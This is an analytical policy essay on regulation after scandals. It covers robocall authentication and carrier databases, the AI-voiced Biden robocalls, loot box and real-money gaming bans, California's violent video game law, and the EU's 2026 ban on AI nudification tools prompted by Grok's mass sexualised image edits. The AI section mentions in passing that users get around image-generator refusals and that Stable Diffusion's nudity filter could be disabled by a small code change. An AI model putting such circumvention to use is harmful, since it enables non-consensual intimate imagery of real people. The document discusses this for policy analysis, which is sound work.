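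Later orders extended the duty to carriers that bring in foreign calls and to the first carrier that receives an unsigned call along the route. By December 2025 only two hardship extensions remained, one for small satellite phone companies and one for carriers that cannot obtain the credentials needed to sign, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). Only 105 companies, about 1% of those that had filed with the agency, had claimed the credentials extension, and many of the 105 had not fully explained why they needed it.

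The FCC also created the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register in which every provider must describe how it keeps illegal calls off its network. Since September 2021, carriers have had to refuse calls from any domestic provider that isn't in it. The FCC can therefore come close to shutting down a phone company by removing it from the database, without having to collect a fine.

The agency used this power sparingly until December 2024, when it told more than 2,400 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should not be removed. In August 2025 it removed over 1,200 of them and gave other carriers two business days to stop taking their calls. By September it was pursuing more deficient filings (Mintz, 2025).

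These removals were mostly about paperwork. A provider could be removed for not filing a plan even if it had never carried an illegal call, while a fraudulent provider could stay listed by filing a plausible one. A company that won't fill in a form is unlikely to be screening its customers carefully, so a missing plan is a reasonable warning sign, but a weak one. The FCC did not think the removals had solved the problem, and said in December 2025 that bad actors were still using internet phone companies to get around its protections (FCC, 2025). By April 2026 the database had 10,872 providers.

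### What has happened to robocalls

The longest series comes from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and estimates the national total from the calls its users receive.

| Year | US robocalls | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30.5 billion | |
| 2018 | 47.8 billion | The FCC fined Abramovich |
| 2019 | 58.5 billion | Congress passed the TRACED Act |
| 2020 | 45.9 billion | The pandemic closed many call centres |
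| 2021 | 50.5 billion | Large carriers had to sign calls |
| 2022 | 50.3 billion | Small carriers without their own networks had to sign |
| 2023 | 55.0 billion | The remaining small carriers had to sign |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion | |
| 2025 | 40.8 billion by the end of September | The FCC removed over 1,200 providers |
| 2026 | 4.25 billion in June | |

The 2025 figure, from YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025), was about 5% higher than in the same months of 2024. The June figure, from YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), equals about 51 billion a year. Five years after the signing deadline, Americans receive about as many robocalls as they did in the year the deadline took effect.

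That doesn't prove the Act failed. The total nearly doubled between 2017 and 2019 and then stopped growing, but the pandemic interrupted the growth more than a year before the signing deadline, so signing can't have caused that interruption. YouMail counts the pharmacy's reminders along with the scams, so a rise in reminders could hide a fall in scams. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* notes that complaints to the FCC fell significantly, to 906,622 for the five years from 2020 to 2024, though people may also have stopped bothering to complain.

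Harm to victims is still large. Americans received 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025, with losses of $2 billion, according to Megaw's *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (2026). WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reports that unwanted calls are declining but that victims of scam calls lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026.

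The FCC's assessments have become less confident. Its first report to Congress, in 2022, found that signing calls was effective at confirming caller ID but that some providers did it inconsistently, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. For its next report, the agency asked whether it should judge signing by its effect on illegal calls, which is a harder test and the one the public cares about. The FCC wrote in the May 2026 proposal that "many bad actor providers remain".

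### A few dozen bad carriers among thousands

ZipDX told the FCC that 45 carriers account for 90% of the problem calls it analysed. If those were the only harmful carriers in the database, a rule binding all 10,872 would reach harmful carriers only about 0.4% of the time. Binding every carrier still makes sense because a list of 45 names would soon be out of date, as the listing of Blender was, and because officials can identify the 45 only because the other carriers keep records and help with tracing.

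Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what the rules cost small carriers. Each carrier has to write a plan, keep it updated and certify it every year. Unless exempt, it also has to get its own signing credentials and either buy software or pay a vendor. The FCC expects its new proposals to cost little for companies that already take their duties seriously, but its cost-benefit discussion gave no dollar figure and it asked how the proposals would affect small providers.

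Americans reported losing $948 million to phone fraud in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that the FCC cites. By the break-even test, rules that prevented a tenth of those losses would justify spending up to roughly $8,700 a year per registered provider. Counting unreported losses and the nuisance to everyone else would raise that limit. Signing software for a rural phone company could plausibly cost less than $8,700 a year. If the rules prevented only 1% of the fraud, though, the limit would fall to about $870, which probably wouldn't cover the software.

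The rules also burden some callers. Deaf people can use video relay services, in which a sign-language interpreter places the call and speaks for them. Convo, which runs such a service, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C, which would make other carriers more likely to block them or mark them as spam. The FCC is considering whether to require an A for such calls.

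The rules' weak point has been that carriers earn money from the traffic they are supposed to refuse. One small company, SK Teleco, kept sending scam calls through other carriers even after those carriers had received repeated notices about it. The body that oversees call signing told the FCC that it had permanently expelled companies only for unpaid fees or missing revenue data, except where the FCC had acted first.

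The May 2026 proposal tries to change the incentive. Every carrier would have to investigate the companies that send it calls, learn who owns them and cut off those that transmit illegal calls. The base penalty for failing to do so would be $2,500 per call. For a carrier that earns a tenth of a cent on each call, one penalty would equal the income from 2.5 million calls. The rule would still bind every carrier, but a carrier with honest suppliers would have little to do after the first check, while a carrier that deals with one of the 45 would risk ruin. The proposal seems more promising than another round of signing deadlines, if the FCC collects these fines better than it collected the old ones.

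### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI software. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Kramer, who had done work for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, later said he wanted to show how dangerous AI could be.

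The FCC responded 18 days later, on 8 February, by ruling that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already required callers to get consent before using an artificial or recorded voice in calls to mobile phones and in many calls to homes. The agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, so, as with STIR/SHAKEN, much of the thinking came before the scandal.

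The ruling binds people who place calls, not companies that make voice software or people who use AI voices in films or audiobooks. A clinic can still use an AI voice for reminders if its patients have agreed to automated calls. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The response was arguably well targeted because the FCC closed a possible loophole with almost no burden on honest users, and it didn't have to decide which AI systems were dangerous.

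The ruling would not have stopped Kramer, though. His message was a recording, so the 1991 law already applied to it, and a man impersonating the president would not have asked for consent. The ruling matters more for software that holds a live conversation. Such software plays no recording, so its users might have argued that the 1991 law didn't cover them.

The duties on carriers helped officials catch Kramer. Investigators traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put them on the network. Lingo had given 3,978 of them an A rating. It had relied on its customer's general assurance about the numbers it would use, without checking that the customer had a right to the number used for these calls. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more strictly. The next month the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a separate law against harmful spoofing.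 New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it.

A week after the acquittal, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges in private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, which weakened rulings like the one on AI voices. A judge could now decide that a conversational AI voice is not "artificial" in the sense Congress meant in 1991, and only an amendment to the statute would rule that out.

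## Rules that cover a whole type of product: video games and online betting games

Phone companies can screen callers because every call passes through their networks. When a game causes a scandal, lawmakers have more often regulated the whole type of product, telling everyone who makes or sells it to stop or to keep it away from children. Officials then don't have to tell good firms from bad ones, but they need a definition that covers the right products. Belgium, India and California each tried this, and each ran into a different problem.

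### Loot boxes in Belgium

A loot box is a bundle of random rewards in a video game. Players earn some boxes by playing and buy others with money. About 80% of the top-earning games in Western countries sell them, according to *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, 2026).

The scandal came in November 2017, just before Electronic Arts released *Star Wars Battlefront II*. People playing early versions could pay for boxes containing "star cards", which made their characters stronger in matches against other players. Players protested so fiercely that the company removed the paid boxes before the launch. Belgian reporters asked whether such boxes were gambling, and the country's Gaming Commission, which licenses casinos and betting, examined four big games.

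Belgium could regulate loot boxes under its existing gambling act of 1999. Most countries treat a game as gambling only if the prize is worth real money, but the Belgian act has no such condition. It requires a game, a stake, a win or loss "of any kind" and some element of chance, however small. *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018) applied that definition for the Commission.

| Game | What players paid | What the boxes held | Finding |
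|---|---|---|---|
| *Overwatch* | Money for each box | Costumes and other decoration | Illegal gambling |
| *FIFA 18* | Points bought with money | Footballers for the player's team | Illegal gambling |
| *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* | About €0.03 for a box and €2.10 for the key | Weapons and weapon designs that players could resell for money | Illegal gambling |
| *Star Wars Battlefront II* | Only credits earned by playing, after the launch | Star cards | Not gambling |

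The game that started the inquiry was the only one of the four that complied. The definition also didn't cover its players' complaint that buyers could gain an advantage over everyone else. *Overwatch* boxes were illegal even though they gave no advantage in a match, while a game could still legally sell a stronger weapon at a fixed price.

The definition fits the risk of gambling harm much better, because loot boxes and slot machines both involve paying for a random result. Xiao and colleagues cite consistent findings that people who spend more on loot boxes report more gambling problems, and that young buyers are more likely to gamble six months later. Those findings don't show whether loot boxes lead people to gamble or people already drawn to gambling buy more of them.

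Naessens warned that firms risked fines of up to €800,000 and their managers up to five years in prison, with double penalties if the victims were minors. Several well-known companies obeyed. Blizzard and Valve, which made *Overwatch* and *Counter-Strike*, stopped selling the boxes to Belgians in 2018. Electronic Arts stopped selling *FIFA* points there in early 2019, and Nintendo withdrew two phone games later that year.

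In mid-2022, the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked whether mobile games were complying with Belgium's ban on paid loot boxes, which are purchases with a random result. He registered his hypotheses in advance and examined the country's 100 highest-earning iPhone games. *Breaking Ban* (2023) reports that 82 of them sold loot boxes, as did 80.2% of those rated suitable for ages 12 and up. The regulator had not enforced the ban because it lacked the resources.

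The exact share depends on what counts as a loot box. Karhulahti (2022), who oversaw the study's peer review and summarised it in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, questioned counting one game in which a player had to buy a season pass, keep playing and exchange the rewards before reaching a box. Xiao also counted social casino games, where people pay to play imitation slot machines but can never win money. The Commission confirmed that these are gambling under Belgian law, though some earlier studies had left them out. Even a much stricter count would show that the ban is widely ignored.

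Only firms that ignored the ban kept their Belgian income from loot boxes. Xiao argues that these firms also gained, because when a responsible company withdraws a game, a non-compliant game takes its place on the chart. One of his reviewers pointed out that a game can climb the chart without winning any customers, since fans of the withdrawn game may stop spending. The reviewer is right, but firms still have an incentive to ignore the ban. If a firm has a 1% chance of paying the full €800,000, its expected fine is €8,000, which is trivial for a top-earning game. Parents may also have relaxed because they believed the loot boxes were gone.

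Karhulahti warned against calling the ban a failure too soon. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining anyone who doesn't, and helmet use has risen from 35% to 60%. Something similar happened on a small scale in Belgium. Xiao's *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* records that the makers of *Roblox* and *Empires & Puzzles* stopped selling loot boxes there after newspapers reported Xiao's results in August 2022.

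Later evidence is discouraging, though. Xiao and colleagues searched Meta's public archive of advertisements for 372 games known to contain paid loot boxes or casino features. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they found advertisements for 172 of these games in Belgium and 174 in the Netherlands, which had no comparable ban. A few of the games may have dropped their loot boxes since earlier researchers listed them, but that could hardly explain such similar totals. Belgian players can also get around the blocks that law-abiding firms put up, for example by switching their phone's app store to another country. In one survey, at least 13.3% of the Flemish teenagers who opened paid loot boxes admitted to getting around the restrictions.

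By September 2022, Belgium's Gaming Commission was suggesting that allowing loot boxes under safety conditions might protect players better than a general ban. In December 2024 it admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce", in a report cited in Xiao's *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. The Netherlands is nevertheless planning a ban modelled on Belgium's, according to *Heavy spenders in digital games*, a study of adolescent players.

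Apple was better placed all along to enforce the ban, because it runs the store that carried all 82 games and could remove them without tracing foreign developers. In January 2025 an Antwerp court agreed that paid loot boxes are illegal, in a player's case against Apple. It asked the European Union's highest court whether Apple could be liable for hosting them, but the two sides settled before that court could answer.

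### India's ban on playing for money

Unlike Belgium, which applied an old law to a new product, India entirely replaced its old distinction between games of skill and gambling. Its Supreme Court had held since the late 1960s that rummy was mainly a game of skill and so fell outside the gambling laws. Companies built a large industry on that ruling, offering online rummy, poker and fantasy cricket. In fantasy cricket, people pay to enter a contest, pick a team of real players and win money if the team does well.

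No single offender prompted the change. Ministers cited suicides among players who had fallen into debt, along with fraud, money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The government estimated that 450 million people were losing a total of more than 200 billion rupees a year, or about 440 rupees (roughly $5) each. If that estimate is anywhere near right, the serious harm must fall on a small share of players who lose far more. The suicides are evidence that such players exist, but not of how many there are, and few suicides have a single cause.

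India's Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act in August 2025. It bans any online game in which people pay or stake money in the hope of winning money, whether the game depends on skill, chance or both. Companies may not advertise such games, and banks may not process the payments. Anyone who offers one faces up to three years in prison and a fine of 10 million rupees. The Act doesn't punish players, and it doesn't ban e-sports or games without stakes.

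This definition is better drafted than the old test. Judges had argued for decades over how much skill a card game takes, but anyone can see whether a game takes in and pays out money. However, the definition treats a person who stakes 50 rupees on a cricket match the same as one who is gambling away the rent. Limits on deposits or losses would have been better targeted at the people at risk. In 2023 the government planned a milder system in which industry bodies would vet games, but it never recognised any such body.

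Dream11, the largest fantasy sports company, stopped its paid contests within days of the ban and gave up its sponsorship of the national cricket team. Mobile Premier League, another big platform, prepared to cut about 60% of its Indian staff. Trade groups had warned that the ban would close more than 400 companies and destroy 200,000 jobs, but they were trying to stop the bill, so the true losses may be smaller.

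Tax demands were already putting heavy pressure on the industry. Webindia123's *Online gaming firms move Supreme Court seeking review of verdict* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a 28% levy and rejected challenges to retrospective demands of more than 1.5 trillion rupees. Tupikova's *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%* (2026) reports that tax officers cut three of the largest demands by 75% in October. The Act clearly caused the sudden shutdown of August 2025, but some of these companies might have failed later anyway.

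It is less clear whether the ban stopped the betting. One of India's best-known laundering cases of recent years concerned Mahadev, a betting network run from Dubai that was already illegal. A ban on firms with Indian offices and tax records does little against an operation like that, and may send it customers. SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a campaign group told the Supreme Court it had given the government a list of 2,000 apps still offering betting and gambling in India. If the list is accurate, some apps are evading the ban. It doesn't show how many players moved to them, because nobody made a comparable list before the Act.

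Whether the ban reduces harm depends on the size of that shift. Offshore sites usually offer players less protection. If they do twice as much harm per rupee staked, the ban increases total harm once more than half of the betting moves to them. If only a tenth moves, the ban reduces total harm by 80%.

The companies are still fighting the Act in court. On 5 August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hold a final hearing of the petitions against it and asked both sides to complete their written arguments. In a related case, the Court upheld older state bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka in May, and in October it refused to reconsider, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*.

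Those rulings don't settle the challenge to the national Act. Shrivastava (2026), in *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To...*, explains that the judges allowed the state bans under the states' power over public order, which they read to include serious social and economic disturbance. That weakens the argument that games of skill are immune from bans. It might also help the companies a little, because they can argue that Parliament had no power to legislate on a subject that belongs to the states.

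### From school shootings to California's law

In April 1999 two students murdered twelve classmates and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. Reporters soon learned that both were keen players of *Doom*, a game about shooting demons. Families of victims of Columbine and of an earlier shooting in Kentucky sued game makers, but judges dismissed the cases. Indianapolis and St. Louis County restricted children's access to violent games in 2000, and several states followed. California's version, written by State Assembly member Leland Yee, became law in 2005.

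The shootings were weak evidence against violent video games. In 2002 the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks since 1974. Only about one attacker in eight had shown an interest in violent video games, fewer than had shown an interest in violent films or books. The figure is lower partly because some of the attacks happened before such games were common, but nothing in the study suggests that an interest in violent games identifies future attackers, and millions of teenagers who never hurt anyone had the same interest.

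California's law banned the sale or rental of "violent video games" to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. To count as violent, a game had to let players kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. It also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offend community standards of what is suitable for them, and lack serious value for them. The drafters adapted these last three tests from American obscenity law, hoping that judges would treat violent material the way they treat sexual material.

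In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices that games are speech, like books and films, and that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He gave the example of Hansel and Gretel, who bake their captor in an oven. California therefore had to meet strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, by identifying a real problem and showing that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

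California relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson, whose studies link violent games to aggression. The majority found that nearly all of this research showed only correlation, and that the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about as large as those of violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun.

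Given that testimony, the law was badly under-inclusive. California did not restrict cartoons, and it let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child even the most violent games. The state also defended the law as a way to help parents control what their children play. For that purpose the law was over-inclusive, since it also restricted children whose parents didn't mind. Scalia wrote that being too broad for one purpose could not make up for being too narrow for the other.

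His use of under-inclusion is harsher than a cost-benefit test, under which a rule that tackles one source of harm and ignores others can still be worth having. In free-speech cases, though, American judges treat such gaps as a sign that officials may dislike a particular speaker. California also could not have fixed the law by widening it, because a ban that also covered cartoons and fairy tales would have restricted far more speech.

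Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law for a narrower reason. He thought it was too vague for shopkeepers to apply, because killing is common in popular entertainment and people disagree about which depictions of it appeal to a morbid interest. The law also treated small children and 17-year-olds alike. He left open whether a clearer law could be constitutional, and suspected that playing a realistic game might affect children differently from reading a book.

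The two dissenters would have upheld the law on different grounds. Clarence Thomas argued that the Americans who adopted the First Amendment believed parents had complete authority over their children, so nobody had a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Scalia replied that on this view a state could make it a crime to admit a teenager to church or a political rally without a parent's permission.

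Stephen Breyer thought the law a modest restriction, since parents could still buy the games. He listed many studies on both sides and would have deferred to the legislature where experts disagreed. He also found it odd that a state may stop a 13-year-old from buying a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which the player tortures and kills her. His point about consistency is strong, but his argument from the evidence is weaker, because he admitted that he could not say whether the studies on his side were right, and the state had the burden of proof.

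Later research has mostly supported the majority's view that the effect is small. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reaffirmed a small but reliable link between violent games and behaviour such as yelling and pushing. It found too little evidence to connect the games with violent crime.

### The industry's own age ratings

By 2011 the American video game industry had set some limits of its own on selling violent games to children. In 1993 Senator Joseph Lieberman held hearings on games including *Mortal Kombat*, in which players could rip out an opponent's spine. Mental Floss' *‘Finish Him!’* recounts that he would have preferred a ban but expected First Amendment problems, so he urged companies to rate their games and threatened government oversight if they didn't. Sega had already set up its own ratings council that June, according to a history published by the Entertainment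 Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the industry created in 1994 to rate all companies' games.

The board issued its first ratings on 16 September 1994 and gave *Doom* an M, for mature players, according to GameSpot's *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group*. Nearly every game sold in American shops has a rating, because console makers require one and big retailers rarely stock unrated games. The ratings don't formally ban any game, but the strictest, Adults Only, comes close to a ban in practice because the console makers and most large shops refuse to carry games with that rating.

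Ratings made violent games safer to sell, because a company could no longer be accused of hiding what was in them. Lieberman probably didn't expect this. According to Digital Trends, Nintendo, which had censored the first *Mortal Kombat*, relaxed its policy once ratings existed and released the sequel uncensored. Adults who like such games benefited, and parents got information they had lacked.

Ratings keep the games from children only if shops enforce them. In a 2004 report, the Federal Trade Commission found that 69% of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 were able to buy an M-rated game. By 2009 the figure was about 20%, close to the 18% of retailers who sold alcohol to under-age buyers in a 2005 study. Alito credited the drop partly to the threat of legislation, and feared that shops would grow careless once the Court had removed that threat. That had not happened by 2013, when the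 Commission reported that 13% of its under-age shoppers were able to buy an M-rated game.

The same industry has done much worse with loot boxes. Rating bodies in America and Europe now require a warning on games that sell random items, but the study *Beneath the label* found compliance unsatisfactory. Britain chose industry rules over a ban, and *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* found poor compliance on Apple's store too. In the second half of 2024, after the rules took effect, none of the top-earning iPhone games with loot boxes asked for a parent's consent before letting minors buy them, and only 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes.

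A voluntary label worked about as badly on phones as a criminal ban did in Belgium. The age ratings worked better because console makers could reject unrated games and shop assistants could refuse to sell to children. On phones, only Apple and Google can do either, and they take a share of what players spend.

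## Rules that exempt products with safeguards: AI tools that undress people in photos

AI image generators are harder to define in a ban than loot boxes or betting games, because the same program can remove a stranger from a holiday photo or undress someone in it. To stop the second use without losing the first, lawmakers can write a safeguard condition, a clause that exempts a product from a ban if it has adequate protections against misuse. The European Union passed one in 2026 after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X.

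### What Grok's users made

In late December 2025, X began letting people edit pictures with Grok. A user could reply to a photo a woman had posted and ask Grok to show her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear publicly under the original. Thousands of people did so, and some used pictures of children.

In January 2026, The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, published an estimate based on a random sample of 20,000 images. It estimated that about three million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over eleven days were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

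The group's total depends heavily on its definition, which included realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. The group also didn't look at users' requests, so the three million include pictures of invented people as well as altered photos of real ones. The figure for children is based on about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Even so, both counts are far too high to be the work of a few rogue users.

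Regulators first turned to existing laws. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later with one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. French prosecutors were also investigating. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked certain requests in countries where the results were illegal.

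Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that blaming the people who typed the requests misses much of the problem. Platform law mostly assumes that users make harmful content and a company hosts it, but here the company's own product made the images on request. Deleting them and suspending users takes more work with every new image and doesn't make the next one any harder to create. Blocking by country doesn't help much either, because someone abroad can make a fake of a British woman that reaches Britain within minutes.

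This argument is convincing about Grok, which did almost nothing to block harmful requests. It is weaker when applied to a product that blocks such requests unless people work hard to get around its safeguards. A safeguard condition is meant to distinguish between these two kinds of product.

### How the ban got into a bill about paperwork

Undressing apps had been spreading for years and had already caused scandals in several countries. The German news report *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament and notes that Grok drew more public attention than any of the small apps had.

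Supporters of the ban could add it to an existing bill, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Governments needed the bill to pass before 2 August 2026, when the Act's rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have taken effect without the necessary technical standards. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the ban as an addition made in the wake of the Grok scandal.

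| Date | Stage | What the text would ban |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission's proposal | Nothing on undressing tools |
| March 2026 | Positions of Parliament and of the Council, which represents national governments | Systems that make realistic intimate images of a person without consent, unless they have effective safeguards |
| 7 May 2026 | Deal between the two | Systems sold for this purpose, systems sold without reasonable safeguards, and use for this purpose |
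| 8 July 2026 | Final regulation | Systems intended for this purpose, systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and use for this purpose |

The word "effective" in the March drafts became "reasonable and adequate" in the law. A regulator can judge whether a filter is effective by its results alone, but whether it is reasonable also depends on what the company could fairly have done. The change therefore gives a better defence to a company that tried hard and failed.

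Parliament approved the whole package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Some of the strongest criticism came from groups that wanted to protect victims. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights, Amnesty International and other organisations, points out that the AI Act already let the Commission propose new bans every year after a proper review. The paper argues that lawmakers rushed this ban through the wrong procedure, without consulting the people it affects. The groups' preferred procedure would almost certainly have taken longer, but it might have produced clearer wording.

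### What the law asks of a product

The ban, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Consent is no defence under the second ban, but the police and people testing a system's safety have exemptions.

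A company may not offer a system in the EU if it intends the system to make such material. It may not offer any other system if all of these are true:

- The system's design makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- People can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

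The ban applies to companies and models of any size, unlike the EU's special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which depend on thresholds.

Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the regulation, gives examples of safeguards. Before and during training, a developer can remove sexual images from the data and teach the model to refuse certain requests. While the system runs, the operator can block requests or scan each picture before the user sees it. Afterwards, the operator can look for patterns of abuse, restrict users and act on complaints.

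Under the same recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of prohibited output. The assessment must account for tricks that users can be expected to try. The standard rises as technology improves, so a filter that is adequate this year may not be next year. The recital is in some tension with the binding article, because a filter can reduce a risk substantially without preventing it "reliably". Recitals help judges interpret an article but cannot override it.

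The rule for users is much narrower and applies only to someone who uses a system in order to make the forbidden material, including by getting around its safeguards. A designer who makes a lawful advertisement with a badly protected image generator does not break it, nor does someone who gets a nude by accident. The AI Act also generally exempts people from its duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo will usually be a matter for criminal law. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, point to an EU directive that will require every member state from 2027 to make it a crime to produce such images and share them publicly.

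### What the ban leaves out

Recital 12 excludes several kinds of image:

- cartoons and physically impossible bodies
- nudes of people whom nobody could identify
- partly clothed pictures that reveal no intimate parts
- edits to an existing intimate picture that don't expose more, such as a new background or better contrast
- clothes-fitting apps and medical uses, if the person has given explicit consent whenever intimate parts are visible

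Recital 14 justifies the ban's interference with free expression and business by these limits, and describes the prohibitions as "closely tailored". It also stresses that companies whose products aren't meant for this purpose need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

That claim is largely right about the text, but the law is also too narrow for the case that prompted it. Seck and Maier observed in March that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis and so would not necessarily fall under the proposed bans. The final regulation keeps that gap, so the estimate of three million images is a poor guide to how much the ban would have prevented. Lawmakers may still have made the better choice, since a ban on fake bikini pictures would also cover swimwear shops, holiday snaps and a good deal of satire. Privacy or harassment laws may protect some of the women the regulation leaves out.

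A Minnesota law lets officials fine companies $500,000 per violation for enabling users to create nude images of real people. xAI sued shortly before the law took effect on 1 August 2026. The company says the law restricts free speech, while the state calls it narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue. He called the constitutional questions complex and has yet to decide them. He also described the harm from these images as undisputed, which gives Minnesota an advantage that California lacked in the violent games case.

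### Four products put to the test

| Product | Does its maker intend such images? | Could users easily get them? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated undressing app | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| General image model with filters | No | Depends on the filters | Lawful if the filters are adequate |
| Open model with its filters removed | Depends on who offers it | Yes | Banned for whoever removes the filters and offers the result |
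| Medical imaging tool | No, if patients consent | Rarely | Lawful |

In theory, an undressing app is an easy case, because its operator could escape the ban only by showing that everyone in the pictures had agreed. Under recital 12, such a system should collect and demonstrate consent reliably. Most sites instead ask the uploader to tick a box, which should count for very little because it doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed.

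For a general model, much depends on how its owner responds when safeguards fail. Koever notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of a person, and that people can get around the blocks. One successful trick doesn't make the product illegal, but if the same trick works for anyone who tries it and the company knows, the output has become foreseeable and reproducible, and the company has to fix the weakness. On this reading, Grok as it worked in early January would have had great difficulty complying where requests produced actual nudity, because users needed no trick.

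Developers publish open models for anyone to download and change. A downloaded model keeps the protection it gained from cleaned training data and trained refusals, although a skilled person can often undo this by training the model further. It loses safeguards that depend on the developer's servers, such as scanning finished pictures or suspending abusive users. Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, feared that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to the biggest companies. The regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Koever explains that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version, which counts as a new system.

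The regulation doesn't say how hard a safeguard must be to remove before removing it counts as a "significant technical modification". People could switch off the nudity filter in the first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model from 2022, by making a small change to its code. If that change doesn't count, the original developer could still be liable for releasing a model with such a weak filter. That seems sensible, since it gives developers a reason to build protection into the model itself.

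A medical program that simulates the result of breast surgery is allowed, even though it shows an identifiable patient's intimate parts, because the patient has explicitly agreed to it. Recital 12 also allows doctors to use such tools on someone who can't consent, such as an unconscious patient in an emergency. That exception appears only in the recital, so hospitals can't be sure that courts will follow it.

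### Who decides what is adequate

No filter can stop every prohibited image, as Seck and Maier point out, so the law has to tolerate some failures. It sets no acceptable failure rate, so officials may interpret "adequate" differently, as they might "reasonably healthy" in Diver's example about pilots. Seck and Maier wanted companies to explain in detail how their safeguards work and let independent experts test them. Under the regulation, safeguards must "demonstrably" reduce the risk, but outsiders have no right to check whether they do.

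A cautious company will respond by filtering more than the law requires. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them for prohibited images. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful requests. It therefore blocks 950 prohibited requests and 9,990 lawful ones, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks are for prohibited images. A narrow ban can thus lead to broad restrictions in the product, and making the filter stricter to satisfy a regulator would normally block even more lawful requests.

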